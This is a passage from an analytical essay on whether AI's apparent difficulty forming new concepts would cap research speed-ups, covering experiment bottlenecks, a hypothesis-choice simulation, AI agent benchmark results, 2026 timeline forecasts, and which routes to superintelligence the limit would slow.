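The share also isn't fixed, because better thinking can change which experiments are necessary. When geneticists want to move a gene from one strain of mice into another, they repeatedly cross the animals with the second strain, which traditionally takes about ten generations, or nearly three years. By testing the DNA of each litter and breeding only from the most suitable animals, they can finish in about five generations, though each generation takes as long as before. If an AI thought 100 times faster and also halved the experiments in the ten-year project, the project would speed up 9.3 times instead of 4.8.

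Running experiments in parallel saves time when they don't depend on one another. A company with a hundred robotic laboratories could test a hundred materials at once. But ten laboratories can't breed five generations at once, because each cross uses the offspring of the last. Forming new concepts probably involves many sequences of dependent experiments, since a surprising result often determines what is worth measuring next.

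Simulation can replace experiments where people already know the relevant laws, as when engineers test a wing's shape on a computer. It is least useful for a new physical concept, because a simulation built from the old concepts can't confirm that the world follows the new one. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so there is almost no wait for experiments. This may partly explain why AI has advanced so much faster in mathematics than in, for example, medicine.

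Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates the bottleneck with agents that look for useful hypotheses and test them. An agent's intelligence is a number *β* between 0 and 1. With probability *β* it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses is productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

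*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

Luuk sets *β* at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 10.9% and 90.1%, so the superintelligent agent progresses about 8.3 times faster. If half are productive, random choices also work well, and the superintelligent agent is only about 1.7 times faster. With these values of *β*, the ratio can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9. In the simulations it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

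The time each test takes also matters. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery in a physical setting, where each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting, where each took one. Luuk also added steps that required slow authorisation, as a clinical trial does. In the digital setting, this cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 to 2.8, because both had to wait equally long for permission.

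The ceiling of 9 comes from the values that Luuk chose for *β*, and nobody has measured *β* for a human scientist. The model also assumes that intelligence doesn't change what a test can reveal. A good experimenter can sometimes design a test that rules out half of the remaining possibilities, and ten such tests are enough to single out one hypothesis among a thousand. On the other hand, the simulation supplies the hypotheses that Luuk's agents choose from, so it leaves out the difficulty of coming up with them. If the right hypothesis needs a concept that an agent doesn't have, the agent can't choose it, however high its *β*.

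### Whether AI research needs new concepts

AI research matters most for the pace of progress, because AI systems that improve AI could speed up everything else. Its experiments are also mostly digital. Researchers can test a new training method by training a model with it, which takes minutes to months and goes faster with more computing power. New chips are an exception, since someone has to manufacture them.

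According to Genewein and colleagues, the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms comes mostly from many incremental changes, with a small contribution from breakthroughs such as the transformer. If a typical change improves efficiency by 2%, tripling efficiency takes about 56 changes. An AI could plausibly find many such changes without forming any new concept. Even the learning rule that Oh and colleagues found by machine search came from a space of possible rules that people had defined.

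However, this record has the same weakness as the patents. Thousands of small improvements to the transformer were possible only because somebody had proposed it in 2017. The figure also measures how efficiently a model reaches a level of performance that earlier models already reached, so it is weak evidence of what it takes to reach a new one. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods are not enough for human-level AI, and that models still need, for instance, a way to keep learning after training. Researchers may be able to add this by combining known techniques, but nobody can be sure until it works.

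AI agents already do much of the incremental work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's own agents contribute to its research. In October they completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents had a 79% success rate in monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's success rates exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome, and that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

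Tasks of a few hours make up a large part of an AI researcher's job. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives cleaning data and launching experiments as examples. But we can't tell from OpenAI's figures whether agents form concepts, because a researcher who hands over a task has already decided what needs doing. An agent could complete every such task while people still supplied all the new ideas.

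AI also does best where success is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. For tasks that are easy and cheap to check, this length is about 20 times that for the standard tasks of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a half to a third of the length for METR's tasks. This fits Cao and Yang's view that the verifier matters a great deal, although a task can be hard to check without needing a new concept.

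AI research may also become harder as the easy improvements run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. Those extra researchers would solve the problem if research just needs more of the same kind of work. But if research has become harder because people have used up the best combinations of known ideas, they will mostly be searching through the weaker combinations that remain.

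### What the forecasts assume

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They mean AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

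Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times faster. In August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Amdahl's formula implies that, to make research 1.7 times faster, AI must have removed at least 1 − 1/1.7, or 41%, of the time it used to take.

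Most of the methods in the update extend a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated or the speed-up that its staff report. Extending the simple trends gives dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. None of the methods in the update's summary includes a separate limit on forming concepts.

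The closest thing to one is "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run. One of the forecasts extends AI's recent growth in this skill in a straight line until it passes the best human researchers. If AI could only recombine known ideas, its taste might keep improving while good combinations were plentiful and then level off. The trend so far can't rule this out, because it would look the same until the levelling-off began.

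The group's earlier forecasts have a similar gap. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predict when AI will replace human programmers from how much it speeds them up. If programmers work twice as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 1. They measure how long this gain takes to double, then extrapolate until it reaches the level they expect of a fully automated programmer. This method is sensible for coding, where a test suite can check the work, but it doesn't show whether the same systems could invent a successor to the transformer.

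To include the barrier, a forecaster could treat forming new concepts as a part of research that AI doesn't speed up. If that part takes a fifth of the time, AI could make research at most five times faster, however good it became at everything else. This would rule out an explosion in the strict sense, in which progress speeds up without limit, but progress would still be extremely fast. If algorithms now improve threefold in a year, five years of such progress in one year would improve them 243-fold (3⁵). Research getting harder would reduce that figure, perhaps by a lot.

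The barrier would therefore affect the two forecasts differently. If there were enough incremental gains to find, a company might prefer AI researchers that only recombine existing concepts to brilliant people working without AI. In that case the forecast for 2027 could be right even if the barrier is real. The other forecast, that AI will outperform experts at virtually all tasks, is broader and includes fields in which experiments are slow. But most top experts never form a new basic concept, so AI could outperform nearly all of them without forming one either. The barrier casts much more doubt on forecasts of what happens afterwards, especially those in which AI soon transforms physics or biology.

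### Which route to superintelligence would suffer most

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could all happen at once. One is to keep scaling up computing power, data and models. If the barrier is real, a larger model trained on more human data would know more and be more reliable, but might still be unable to form new concepts. More computing power would still allow more copies of the model to run, so this route would gradually turn into another of the four, in which superintelligence comes from many AIs working together.

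The need for new concepts would slow collectives least, because they rely on division of labour and speed. They could also include people. A few thousand scientists might supply new concepts while millions of AI systems worked out the consequences and looked for applications. New concepts would then appear at roughly the human rate, but each would become useful much sooner. Euler and others took decades to recast Newton's mechanics in terms of calculus, and a large AI workforce might do work like that in weeks.

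A third route is a paradigm shift, meaning a fundamentally different way to build AI. A lack of new concepts seems likely to slow progress most directly here. Yet the possibilities that Genewein and colleagues mention, such as analogue computing or reinforcement learning from the start of training, already have names and researchers working on them. A shift may only require someone to make one of these work. If it requires something nobody has thought of, progress on this route would continue to depend on human researchers.

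The barrier could slow the remaining route, recursive self-improvement, the most, because that route's expected speed comes from taking people out of the process. Genewein and colleagues divide it into three mechanisms. AI systems can improve their own code and hardware designs, produce data and tools that later systems learn from, or specialise and reinvest the resources they save. The barrier would hardly affect specialisation. It could weaken the production of data and tools, since systems that learn from one another's output would pass on the same human concepts. It would affect code and hardware design once the systems had exhausted the improvements that known ideas allow.

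Jeannot also warns that AI tuned to work within existing frameworks could produce so many incremental results that fundamental changes become rarer. If companies then employed fewer human researchers, as the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher suggests they might, they could lose their main source of new concepts just as their AI systems began to need them.

Genewein and colleagues warn that the need for new concepts could limit self-improvement to the pace of empirical science. This seems too pessimistic for a system that improves its own software, because testing a new concept about learning algorithms takes only a computer, unlike testing one about cells or particles. The limit would apply mainly to improving hardware and to whatever a superintelligence then tried to discover about the physical world.

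Self-improvement might also remove the barrier. Genewein and colleagues suggest interactive and reinforcement learning as a remedy, which builds on methods that researchers already use. If combining these methods well is enough, AI systems that can only recombine existing concepts could help build successors that form their own, and the slowdown might be short. But if the remedy needs a concept that nobody has yet, the systems would have to wait for a person to think of it.
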